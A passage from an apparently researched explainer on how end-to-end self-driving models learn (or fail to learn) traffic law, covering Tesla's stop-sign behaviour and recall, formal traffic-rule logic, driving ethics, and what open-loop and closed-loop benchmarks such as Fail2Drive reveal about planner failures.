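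The proportion in this example comes from a test drive of version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's supervised driving software, which chief executive Elon Musk streamed in August 2023. According to Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, Musk said there was no line of code for stopping at a stop sign. Elluswamy, who was in the car with him, said only 0.5% of humans actually stop.

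Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* instead reports the figure as the share of drivers who stop completely at every stop sign. That share excludes a driver who stops completely at nine signs out of ten, so complete stops could be much more common in the recordings than 0.5%. Neither article gives the data behind the number.

Musk also said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Kothari does not describe how. One way is to delete the rolling stops, which would leave 5,000 clips out of a million if 0.5% show complete stops. Another is to keep them and weight each complete stop 199 times as heavily in the loss, so that complete and rolling stops have equal total weight. The training had not fully worked by the time of the drive, when the car slowed down at one junction, crossed the painted line and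 continued without stopping.

Deleting clips of rolling stops can also create a shortcut. Many drivers who stop completely do so because another car is crossing in front of them. If most of the remaining clips show this, the network may learn to stop for traffic but still roll through empty junctions. A tester can check by simulating the same empty junction with and without the stop sign, much as Bansal and colleagues did for ChauffeurNet. A network that stops only when the sign is there has learned to respond to it. But if legislators repealed the rule, the network would keep stopping until engineers retrained it.

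### A rolling stop that people programmed

An earlier version of Tesla's software rolled through stop signs for a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the American road safety regulator, describes a "rolling stop" function that the company introduced in October 2020. It let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held:

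- The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was already travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. CarExpert adds that Tesla advertised the rolling-stop function as part of an "Assertive" driving mode, which also kept a smaller gap to the car in front. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) quotes Musk defending the function by saying there were "no safety issues". Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to it, but still recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled it with a software update.

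So explicit knowledge can be wrong about the law too. The developers had written an exception that the law does not contain, and the program followed it. But because they had written it down, the regulator could discuss the exact conditions with them. Tesla decided to disable the function ten days after first meeting with NHTSA about it, although by then the function had been in cars for 15 months. A habit that a model has copied from drivers has no setting that turns it off. According to Teslarati, Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk mentions a study by American safety officials on whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate habits such as creeping past stop signs.

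### Why traffic law is hard to write down

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides the job of making a traffic law machine-readable into writing the law as a logical formula and defining each term in the formula as something a car can measure.

The stop sign shows how the first part can go wrong. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) paraphrases Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code as a duty to stop at the junction until there is a safe gap. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time, can express this directly:

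□(arrive → (stopped U gap))

□ means "always", → means "if … then", and U means "until". "Arrive" is true at the moment the car reaches a stop line. This formula has a loophole. An "until" statement is satisfied immediately if its second part is already true, so a car that reaches an empty junction may roll straight through, much as Tesla's function allowed. A better version is:

□(arrive → (¬enter U (stopped ∧ gap)))

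Here ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The car stays out of the junction until it is standing still and has a safe gap at the same time. Strictly, even this version requires a gap to appear eventually, which the car cannot guarantee.

The second step is to define "safe gap". *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) uses a separate formula for this, which requires free space between the car and the junction, followed by a free space on the junction large enough for the car. Somebody still has to choose how far away an approaching lorry must be, which depends on its speed and how well it can brake.

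Exceptions cause more trouble. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* puts them in the "if" part of the rule. A rule about solid lines could then read:

□((solid ∧ ¬blocked) → ¬cross)

This lets the car cross the line when its lane is blocked, but a programmer has to define "blocked". Rule 129 of the UK Highway Code allows drivers to cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cyclist, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. The rule doesn't list a mattress, but most drivers would go round one anyway once the road was clear, and few people would blame them.

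Rules also conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method that the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. Each rule in a "rulebook" measures how badly an outcome violates it, and designers order the rules by priority. When one rule ranks above another, the program looks at the lower one only if two outcomes do equally well on the higher one. Designers may also leave two rules unranked relative to each other. A simple rulebook for the mattress, made up for illustration, might be:

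1. Do not hit a person or a vehicle.
2. Do not hit an object.
3. Do not cross a solid line.
4. Do not delay the journey.

If the oncoming lane is clear, driving straight on violates rule 2, going round the mattress violates rule 3 and waiting violates rule 4. The car therefore waits until somebody removes the mattress, because no amount of delay can outweigh crossing the line. If the designers swap rules 3 and 4, the car goes round the mattress, but it will also cross solid lines to overtake anyone who is driving slowly. The ranking works only if rule 3 contains an exception for a blocked lane, so the designers again have to define "blocked". In CaRL's reward, by contrast, covering enough of the route can make up for speeding.

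### Measuring whether planners obey the law

Formal rules can also be used to test a network that contains none, because a program can check the network's driving against them. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich et al., 2026) adds checks for 34 Russian traffic signs to a simulator and tests planners in 5,800 closed-loop scenes on road layouts from Moscow. In many scenes, breaking the rule is easier than obeying it, for example when the shortest route to the destination uses a prohibited road. To succeed, a planner must obey the sign and reach the destination.

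Eight standard planners succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases, averaged across scene types. CaRL reached its destination most often, in 73.7% of scenes, but had the lowest success rate, 2.9%. Its training had rewarded it for covering the route, which is faster on the prohibited road.

These numbers are limited evidence of what driving models learn. Five of the eight planners were versions of a hand-written car-following formula rather than trained networks. None of the eight had explicit access to the sign rules, so they were not recognising signs and then disobeying them. The result does show that a planner can score well for reaching its destination while frequently breaking traffic law.

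Smirnova and colleagues then added the type of each sign to the input of PlanT-2, an imitation model, and trained the model further on 29,462 simulated drives that obeyed the signs. The drives came from ordinary planners with written constraints added, such as hard braking before a stop line. PlanT-2's success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. It broke the rule under test in 3.4% of scenes, and in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign but did not reach the destination.

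To check whether the network was responding to the signs, the researchers hid each sign's type but left the plate in the scene as an unlabelled object. In 580 scenes, compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%, so the extra training had not simply made the car more cautious. The exception was the pedestrian crossing sign, where compliance stayed at 100%, apparently because the road markings and the pedestrians themselves were enough for the network to comply.

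This is good evidence that an imitation model can learn traffic law if the drivers it copies obey the law and its input includes the signs. It is weaker evidence about cars on real roads, because the simulator gave the network a label for each sign, whereas an end-to-end model has to read the sign from a camera image. Most scenes also tested only one rule, and the benchmark leaves out laws that aren't posted on signs.

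In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) used camera images and real recordings. They gave examples of braking and setting off up to 15 times the normal weight, because braking is rare and would otherwise have little effect on the averaged loss. They also trained the network to predict the colour of the traffic light and the position of the stop line, using labels from an existing perception system.

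The planned path overran the stop line in 6.8% of red-light cases, down from 7.3%, but the model wrongly planned to stop at 3.9% of green lights, up from 3.2%. Both are open-loop results, and the improvement at red lights is small. If complete stops at stop signs really made up 0.5% of recordings, a weight of 15 would raise their share of the total weight to only 7%.

*ExceptionDrive* (2026) describes a harder test, which gave seven planners pairs of scenes, one original and one edited to add hazards or rule conflicts. The best planner responded acceptably to 21.03% of the edited scenes and the worst to 4.86%. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most after an edit but was not the safest planner, so a tester has to check whether the response is appropriate. For conflicts involving signals and rules, the score only measures whether the path stays in a permitted area, so a good score doesn't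 show that the planner understands the rule.

### Collision dilemmas

Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has focused on crashes in which the car must hit one person or another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected about 40 million such choices from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia.

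The visitors were volunteers, and young, educated men were over-represented. The website also gave them no option to treat the two groups equally. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) found that most people chose that option when they had it. The visitors also knew for certain who would die in each case, whereas a real car has only rough probabilities, and braking hard is usually the best response whatever they are. Even a perfect survey would show what people prefer, which may not be what is right.

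In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated and connected driving issued 20 rules that place human life above animals and property, in agreement with the survey. But in an unavoidable accident, the rules prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age or sex, so a car may not spare the young at the expense of the old. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, though they accept that a general program to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission considered real dilemmas too dependent on the particular situation for a standard answer.

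A model trained only to copy drivers has no written rule for such dilemmas, and its training recordings probably contain almost none. Its developer would also find it hard to show that it complies with the German rule on personal features, because age and sex are often visible in camera images. A tester could replace a child with an adult in a simulated scene and compare the model's paths. But a difference may be justified in ordinary driving, since careful drivers slow down near children, who are more likely to run into the road.

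### Everyday risk

A car rarely has to choose whom to hit, but it constantly distributes small risks. When it overtakes a cyclist beside a concrete barrier, for example, moving away from the cyclist brings its own passenger closer to the barrier. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, treat this as a calculation. They define each person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, and score each possible path with a weighted sum:

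J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M

J_B measures the total risk to everyone, J_E measures how unequally the path divides that risk, and J_M reflects the worst harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely. People choose the three weights, and the car takes the path with the lowest score.

The following example uses invented numbers for the cyclist and the barrier. Harm runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is death. J_B is the sum of the two risks, and J_E is the difference between them.

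| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the cyclist | 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.0016 | 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 0.0015 |
| Closer to the barrier | 0.0005 × 0.8 = 0.0004 | 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0015 | 0.0019 | 0.0011 |

The worst harm is 0.8 on both paths, so the third term does not affect the choice. If only total risk matters, the car passes closer to the cyclist. If equality matters more than half as much as the total, the car moves towards the barrier. That path creates slightly more risk overall but shifts most of it from the cyclist to the passenger, who benefits from the journey.

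The formula makes the ethical choice visible, but its result depends as much on the estimates as on that choice. If the true chance of hitting the cyclist on the first path is 0.003 instead of 0.002, the total risk of that path is 0.0025, and the car should move towards the barrier whatever weight the formula gives to equality.

An end-to-end model makes the same trade-off each time it passes a cyclist, although nobody has set a weight for equality. If the recorded drivers passed closely, the model will tend to pass closely too. Testers can measure this from the model's behaviour alone. In a simulator, for instance, they can record how often it leaves a cyclist at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph, as the UK Highway Code advises.

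### Where an end-to-end model's values come from

People make many of the ethical choices in an end-to-end model before the car drives, including whose driving it should copy. Greenspun (2023) quotes Isaacson's biography of Musk, in which a Tesla engineer says that the company uses data from humans only "when they handled a situation well". Human labellers graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Passengers award those stars, so the standard probably reflects their comfort more than the interests of people outside the car.

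Some Tesla labellers have also said that the company told them to ignore signs banning U-turns or right turns on red. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises their accounts, which come from Business Insider's interviews with 17 current and former Tesla workers. One former worker thought the aim was to have the car drive "like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules". In a longer extract that Quartz quotes, seven workers described a relaxed attitude to the rules. The workers' accounts do not show how much the practice affected the finished software.

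Developers also choose how much each error counts in the loss. Sudhakar and colleagues got fewer overruns at red lights but more unnecessary stops at green ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to run a red light than to hold up the traffic behind. Using an ordinary average loss is also a choice, because it weights both errors equally.

Developers, and sometimes owners, also choose the car's driving style. An owner who selects a faster style saves time but adds risk for other road users as well as themselves. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla labellers, five of whom said that clips of FSD regularly showed speeding, which engineers and others above them treated as a low priority. One said that cars regularly exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive mode called "Mad Max". Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did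 not respond to its detailed questions. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that developers can shift Diffusion Planner's balance between safety, comfort and speed without retraining it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, argue that developers should not make such choices alone. Their example is a residential road lined with parked cars, where driving slowly is safer if a child runs out, but driving too slowly holds up everyone else. They want this balance to be transparent so that society can influence it through regulation. They accept that developers may be able to steer an end-to-end model towards some rules, but doubt that regulators could dictate its exact behaviour in every situation. Their company, Mobileye, competes with Tesla and would benefit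 if regulators agreed.

The trade-off in their example is real. On the dry road from the braking formula, an emergency stop takes about 5 metres from 30 km/h and 14 metres from 50 km/h, not counting the distance covered during the reaction time. Somebody has to choose between those speeds, and a purely imitative model copies the choice that the recorded drivers made by habit.

Supporters of end-to-end learning can reply that no regulator could dictate exactly what a human driver does in every situation either. Good drivers edge forward to let an ambulance through, wave a hesitant pedestrian across and go round a mattress that the Highway Code does not mention. Nobody has codified that judgement, but a network may be able to learn it from examples. When designers try to write it all down, a car can get stuck, as the one waiting behind the mattress did.

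This reply is most convincing where the written law has a gap. It is much less convincing for stop signs and speed limits, where legislators have already made a choice and many drivers ignore it. A model that copies those drivers learns their habit of ignoring the rules along with their judgement, because recordings of their driving don't label which is which.

Society can also have a say in how a network drives without reading its weights. A regulator could set a maximum speed past parked cars or a minimum gap to cyclists, then test whether the model keeps to it. The developer could meet the limit through better training data, a different loss function or a separate check on the car's path. But the regulator's tests would cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

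## Testing the model on situations it has not seen

A model that trained on a hundred drives around a fallen mattress may pass a mattress test by repeating a path it learned there. To find out how a model handles something new, a tester needs a scene that meets four conditions:

- The training data contains nothing like it.
- The model drives the car during the test, so that a late reaction leads to a collision.
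- There is a matching familiar scene, with the same road and traffic but, for example, a parked car instead of the mattress. If the model fails both, the mattress may not be the cause.
- A person or a program has already driven the scene successfully. A crash that no driver could have avoided shows nothing about the model.

Few published tests meet all four conditions. Many of the best-known results for end-to-end models come from open-loop tests, in which the model's output does not control the car.

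### Why open-loop scores mislead

Many researchers have compared planners on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They measure the distance between the planned and recorded positions one, two and three seconds ahead, then average the three.

Scoring a planner by its average distance from a recorded drive can favour a plan that would hit an obstacle over one that would stop safely. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a mattress 50 metres ahead. The recorded driver keeps that speed for two seconds, then brakes at 2 metres per second squared and stops 5 metres short of the mattress. A planner that ignores the mattress matches the recording at one and two seconds and is 1 metre too far forward at three, so its average error is 0.33 metres. A planner that brakes at the same rate but starts immediately is 1, 4 and 8 metres behind the recording at those times, so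 its average error is 4.33 metres, 13 times as large.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, showed that a planner can do well on this measure without camera or lidar data. Their small network, AD-MLP, received the car's past path, its speed and similar readings. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used sensors to detect the scene.

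In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path as well, because a human driver had produced it. Their version received only a driving command and the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle. Its average error was 0.35 metres. UniAD and VAD, another camera-based planner, had errors of 0.46 and 0.37 metres when their planning stages also received the car's motion. Without any motion readings, UniAD's error was 1.03 metres, compared with 0.83 for driving straight on at the current speed. Such simple methods do well because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead.

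Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images. It could no longer detect anything, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images alone and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. VAD was relying mostly on the car's own motion, the same cue that leads to causal confusion in training.

The ranking changed when Li and colleagues added a measure of how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. The motion-only network's paths did so in 2.93% of cases and UniAD's in 1.59%. The researchers also tested the written formula that moves UniAD's path away from other road users. It reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%, because it has no term for the edge of the road.

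AD-MLP, the network without sensors, fails almost completely in closed-loop driving. According to *iPad* (2025), it successfully completed none of the 220 short routes in Bench2Drive, a widely used test in the CARLA simulator that covers 44 types of scene. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which uses simulated scenes based on real traffic, AD-MLP succeeded in 1% of cases and UniAD in 47%.

Some researchers still defend open-loop testing. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) attributes the problems to the choice of test scenes and measures rather than the method, and notes that open-loop tests are fast. *DriveE2E* partly supports this. On its more difficult scenes, AD-MLP's open-loop error was 8.36 metres, while UniAD and VAD stayed at about 1 metre. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, also separates such models better, by scoring each plan for collisions,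 leaving the road and other safety failures. Sural and Rajkumar (2026) report in *DriveSafer* that a motion-only network gets 65.6 out of 100 on NAVSIM and UniAD gets 83.4.

Harder scenes and better measures can therefore expose a planner that ignores the road, but they are less reliable for choosing between planners that use their sensors. On Bench2Drive, a model called ReAL-AD has an open-loop error of 0.87 metres and a closed-loop success rate of 10.93%, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*. TCP, an older model, has nearly twice the error, 1.70 metres, but succeeds on 30.0% of routes, according to *MAPLE* (2026). *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes Waymo's finding that open-loop and closed-loop results improve together within one family of models, but notes that this relationship does not hold across different designs. A developer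 can use open-loop error to track versions of one network, but not to choose between designs.

A model can also score well on average and still fail severely in some cases. DiffusionDrive scores 88.1 on NAVSIM, but Sural and Rajkumar found that it scored zero in 653 of 12,146 cases, or about 5%. A zero means the plan hit a moving road user, left the drivable area or went in the wrong direction.

### Closed-loop tests on familiar scenes

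Closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive have risen quickly. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 76.2%, the highest in its comparison, compared with 16.4% for UniAD. But *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that models have already trained in the simulated towns used for the test, and calls Bench2Drive more of a "training" benchmark than a test of driving in new places.

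Closed-loop measures can also have faults. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still, so a car stuck behind a mattress could score very well. Across eight models, the correlation between the comfort score and time spent standing still was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. With a corrected score, the correlation fell to 0.06.

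Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built PlanT 2.0, a driving model whose inputs are easy to change, to find out what a successful model relies on. Instead of camera images, it receives a list of objects from the simulator and a simple map. It learned by copying PDM-Lite, a program that drives by written rules and has exact information about the scene. PlanT 2.0 drives well, succeeding on 83.8% of Bench2Drive routes.

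Researchers moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite lane, and the model still planned to swerve. When they put the site back and removed the traffic cones, leaving a large warning sign in the lane, the model planned to drive straight into the sign. It had apparently learned that cones mean a lane change, wherever they are.

In another test, oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass an obstacle. When the car pointed straight ahead, the model correctly planned to wait. Once the researchers had turned the car by about 10 to 15 degrees, the model planned to drive at normal speed. PDM-Lite only pulls out when the road is clear, so in the recordings a turned car nearly always had a clear road. The model had learned to use the car's angle as a shortcut instead of responding to the traffic.

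PlanT 2.0 had also memorised the shape of PDM-Lite's lane changes. When the researchers started the car closer to an obstacle, it needed to turn more sharply, as a car does when its driver notices a mattress late. The model planned nearly the same path as before and would have hit the obstacle.

These experiments changed one thing at a time, which makes them good evidence about the cause. But the researchers examined individual plans without letting the car carry them out.

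### Fail2Drive

The same team then released *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a closed-loop test, in April 2026. It has 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, with an average route length of 219 metres. One route in each pair is familiar, and the other has the same road and background traffic with one change drawn from 17 new classes of scene. The researchers ran seven learned models with three random seeds each. A run succeeds if the car completes the route in time without a traffic violation.

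| Model | What it receives | Success, familiar | Success, new | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
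| PlanT 2.0 | Object list from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (written rules) | Exact information from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The relative drop is:

drop = (S_familiar − S_new) / S_familiar

SimLingo's success rate, S, fell by 24.3 percentage points, which is 30.6% of its original 79.3%. The average drop for the seven learned models was 22.8%. Of these models, PlanT 2.0 did best on familiar routes but TransFuser++ did best on new ones, so a ranking on familiar routes can be wrong for new ones.

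For a more detailed comparison, Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the success rate S with the driving score D, which gives partial credit to a run with violations:

H = 2·D·S / (D + S)

H is the harmonic mean, and it is high only if both numbers are high. For the four strongest models (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0), the average drop in H depended heavily on what the new scene required:

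- It was 53.6% when the car had to do something new, such as wait at a completely blocked road.
- It was 33.6% when the car had to steer around something unfamiliar.
- It was 7.2% when the car had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar.
- It was about 4% when the car had to ignore an irrelevant object, such as a construction site beside the road.

The last result is less impressive than it looks, because a car that just keeps driving in its lane will pass most of those scenes.

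### What the failures expose

In the wall scenes, a wall blocks the whole road for 60 seconds and then disappears, so the car only has to stop and wait. In four of the five scenes, the wall has a full-size picture of a road on it. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its plan to follow the road in one picture and identified a vehicle in that picture. It was treating the appearance of a road as a sign that the way was clear.

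The fifth wall was plain brick, and the models failed there too, so the pictures alone do not explain the failures. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the road completely, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In one case, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in its way but planned to continue at full speed. Every obstacle in the training scenes had a way past it. The models had learned to go round certain obstacles and otherwise follow the lane, but seem not to have learned the more general rule that a car should stop when there is nowhere to go.

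The unfamiliar obstacles are the closest equivalent to the mattress, because they are large and clearly visible and the car has to steer around them. TransFuser++ got a combined score of 22.8, and the other three models got between 11 and 12. TransFuser++'s lidar data clearly showed one such obstacle, but the model did not draw a box around it. Many of the new objects came from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so a difference in graphics probably doesn't explain the failures. The models apparently swerve when they recognise a familiar object, such as a cone or a standard parked car, rather than when something occupies their lane.

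Changes to construction sites show that models can rely on different cues in the same scene. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33.2 to 0, while SimLingo fell from 75.7 to 56.1. TransFuser++ already handled the standard site badly, so its drop to 0 is weaker evidence than it seems. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones, as in the earlier experiment. Without them, it fell from 100 to 0, even with the large warning sign still there.

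In another scene, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead of the car, which should follow at a safe distance or overtake when it is safe. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of runs. It often slowed down, but its written explanation mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there, and it hit the pedestrians when they paused. It had learned to follow vehicles, but that skill did not carry over to pedestrians.

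The models did much better in scenes that required only slowing or stopping, although these also exposed some shortcuts. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had more collisions when an ordinary car took their right of way than when an emergency vehicle did, because in CARLA's standard scenes only emergency vehicles do this.

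Partly covering stop signs did not affect three of the four models, but it raised SimLingo's stop-sign violations from 6% to 33% of scenes. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation. A tester who looked only at the score might have concluded that SimLingo could not recognise a partly covered sign.

### Failing with the objects already known

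PlanT 2.0 receives object positions directly from the simulator, yet it had the largest average drop. This suggests that better cameras or a better detector would not solve the problem when a camera-based model hits a hay bale.

That argument needs some care, because the object list is incomplete. In its original design, PlanT 2.0 receives pedestrians only when they are moving, and static objects only if they belong to a construction site. It receives no information about fences. Some failures could therefore come from missing inputs. The construction site is the best evidence for the argument, because PlanT 2.0 had the warning sign's position and still did not go round the sign.

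Seyam and colleagues tested two camera-based planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, and found that they had nearly always detected the other vehicle before they crashed. The researchers counted a vehicle as detected if the planner found it in at least half of the relevant frames. With any threshold between 30% and 70%, roughly 90% or more of the collisions were with a detected vehicle.

Those tests used ordinary vehicles, which detectors recognize well. Fail2Drive's unfamiliar obstacles and animals also caused clear detection failures. A model can thus fail because it misses an object or because it has no suitable response to it, and better perception would help only with the first problem.

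### Limits of the Fail2Drive result

The matched pairs do not all measure the same thing. For the scenes with unfamiliar obstacles, the familiar route also has an obstacle, so the drop measures the effect of a new appearance or shape. For the walls, the blocked roads and the pedestrians in the lane, the familiar route is an open road, so the comparison shows that the model can drive that stretch, but not whether it can stop for a familiar object there. A third version with a familiar object blocking the road would help separate the difficulty of the task from the unfamiliarity of the object.

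The places were not all new either, because Fail2Drive takes place in Town13, a large CARLA map that was in PlanT 2.0's training data. On the official CARLA validation routes, also in Town13, leaving the town out of training reduced PlanT 2.0's score from 28.6 to 13.4, although part of the drop may come from the less varied training data. A model in an unfamiliar town might therefore do worse than the Fail2Drive results suggest.

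A defender of end-to-end learning can object that these models trained on little driving data, with little variety. PlanT 2.0 trained on about 500,000 samples. Even at one second of driving per sample, that is only 139 hours, compared with 447,000 hours in Waymo's scaling study. The scenes reused a few standard obstacles, and a program drove through them in a very regular way. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied data as the remedy. Their results show what these networks failed to learn from CARLA, but do not prove that a larger network trained on more varied recordings would fail too. General training on text and images is not enough, since SimLingo had it and still lost 30.6%.

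The written-rule driver, PDMLite-F2D, had only a small loss, but it receives exact information from the simulator, and the researchers extended it specifically to handle the new scenes. Its 95.3% success rate shows that nearly all the scenes can be solved, but not that written rules generalise better than learned ones, because people had seen the scenes before they wrote the rules. A fairer comparison would test the original PDM-Lite, unchanged, on these scenes.

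CARLA's graphics and traffic are also much simpler than reality, and the researchers do not claim that their figures apply to real roads. They argue that a car ought to be robust in simulation first. This argument is reasonable for a wall across the road, but less clearly so for pictures and animals, since a network trained on real images might recognise them in reality but not in CARLA.

### Tests with more realistic scenes

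NeuroNCAP partly addresses the problem of realism by reconstructing scenes from nuScenes recordings. It then adds a vehicle on a collision course. The test is closed-loop, so the camera view changes as the model drives. In the October 2026 results from Seyam and colleagues, SparseDrive scored 4.01 out of 5 and DiffusionDrive 3.62. After the extra training on 50 generated scenes, which roughly halved their collision rates, they scored 4.64 and 4.39.

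Collision rates varied widely with the type of danger. Before the extra training, DiffusionDrive collided with 6.8% of stationary vehicles, 57.0% of oncoming ones and 50.0% of those coming from the side. The first figure is encouraging, but NeuroNCAP mainly tests dangerous movements by ordinary vehicles, so a good score does not predict how a model will respond to an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress on the road.

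Challenger uses generated video of vehicles that cut in, change lanes suddenly or approach in a blind spot. Seyam and colleagues cite a rise in collision rates of up to 26 times compared with ordinary nuScenes scenes. In their own tests, SparseDrive's rate was 1.00% on Challenger and 0.094% on nuScenes, about 11 times higher. DiffusionDrive's was 1.67% and 0.079%, about 21 times higher. These rates are far lower than NeuroNCAP's, but the two are not comparable because Challenger is open-loop. Its hostile vehicles are also placed to come close to the recorded car without touching it.

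Training DiffusionDrive on Challenger-style scenes did not make it safer in closed-loop driving. Seyam and colleagues found that the training cut its collision rate on Challenger from 1.67% to 0.63%, but its collision rate on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test, rose slightly from 37.5% to 38.8%.

Waymo's end-to-end benchmark avoids the problem of artificial images by using unusual clips from the company's real driving logs. The benchmark is open-loop, so it can show that a model's plan for a flooded road is bad, but not whether the car would correct the plan half a second later.

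*CLAP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows two failures of this kind in NAVSIM's real recordings. The vision-language planner RecogDrive planned a path into a temporary work zone in one scene and failed to go round a parked vehicle blocking its way in another. These are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, but they show that trouble with construction sites and blocked lanes also occurs outside CARLA's graphics.

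### How to read a drop or a pass

A lower score in a new scene than in its matched familiar one shows that the change affected the model's driving, provided the model handled the familiar scene reliably. If it did not, the percentage change can be meaningless. UniAD's combined score for steering around obstacles rose by 84.2%, from about 7 out of 100 in the familiar scenes to about 13 in Fail2Drive's new ones, so it performed poorly in both. Repeated runs also matter, because chance alone can move a score by a few points.

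The tester then has to find out what caused the drop. If PlanT 2.0 fails when the cones are removed, it relied on the cones, because nothing else changed. If SimLingo fails at a wall, it may have misread the picture, never learned to wait, or both. Comparing printed walls with brick ones can help separate these explanations. A model whose performance drops may still have some relevant knowledge. For example, it may recognise the object but choose the wrong path.

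A pass is harder to interpret, because the model can do the right thing for the wrong reason. In one Fail2Drive scene, cars are parked at unusual angles. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ sometimes got past a car even though they had wrongly detected it as parked at the standard angle from their training. At a slightly different angle, the same mistake could lead to a collision.

Five passes are also far fewer than the 299 that the mattress calculation required. A model that fails at 45% of such walls would still have a 5% chance of driving correctly in all five scenes. Rerunning the same five scenes with different random seeds checks whether the result is stable, but doesn't test the model on any new walls.

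Passing a test is also weaker evidence that a model can handle new situations once developers have used the test scenes to improve it. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scene definitions and new objects. They allow general training on images from the internet, and it is hard to check whether those images included similar objects. If developers respond to a bad result by adding hay bales to the training data, the car may well improve, but they then need a different obstacle to test whether it has learned to stop for anything else.

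## Reading failures on public roads

When a model fails in a simulator, researchers can rerun the scene with one thing changed, such as the cones around a construction site. After a failure on a public road, investigators have to weigh several possible causes using a single event and records that mostly belong to the manufacturer.

### How to attribute a failure

To find out whether a gap in a learned model's knowledge caused a failure, an investigator has to answer five questions:

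1. Which software was driving? The driving system must have been on, and its exact version matters because an update can replace a hand-written part with a learned one.
2. Did a learned part make the decision? In a mixed design, the fault may lie in a written rule, a map or the ranking of two goals.
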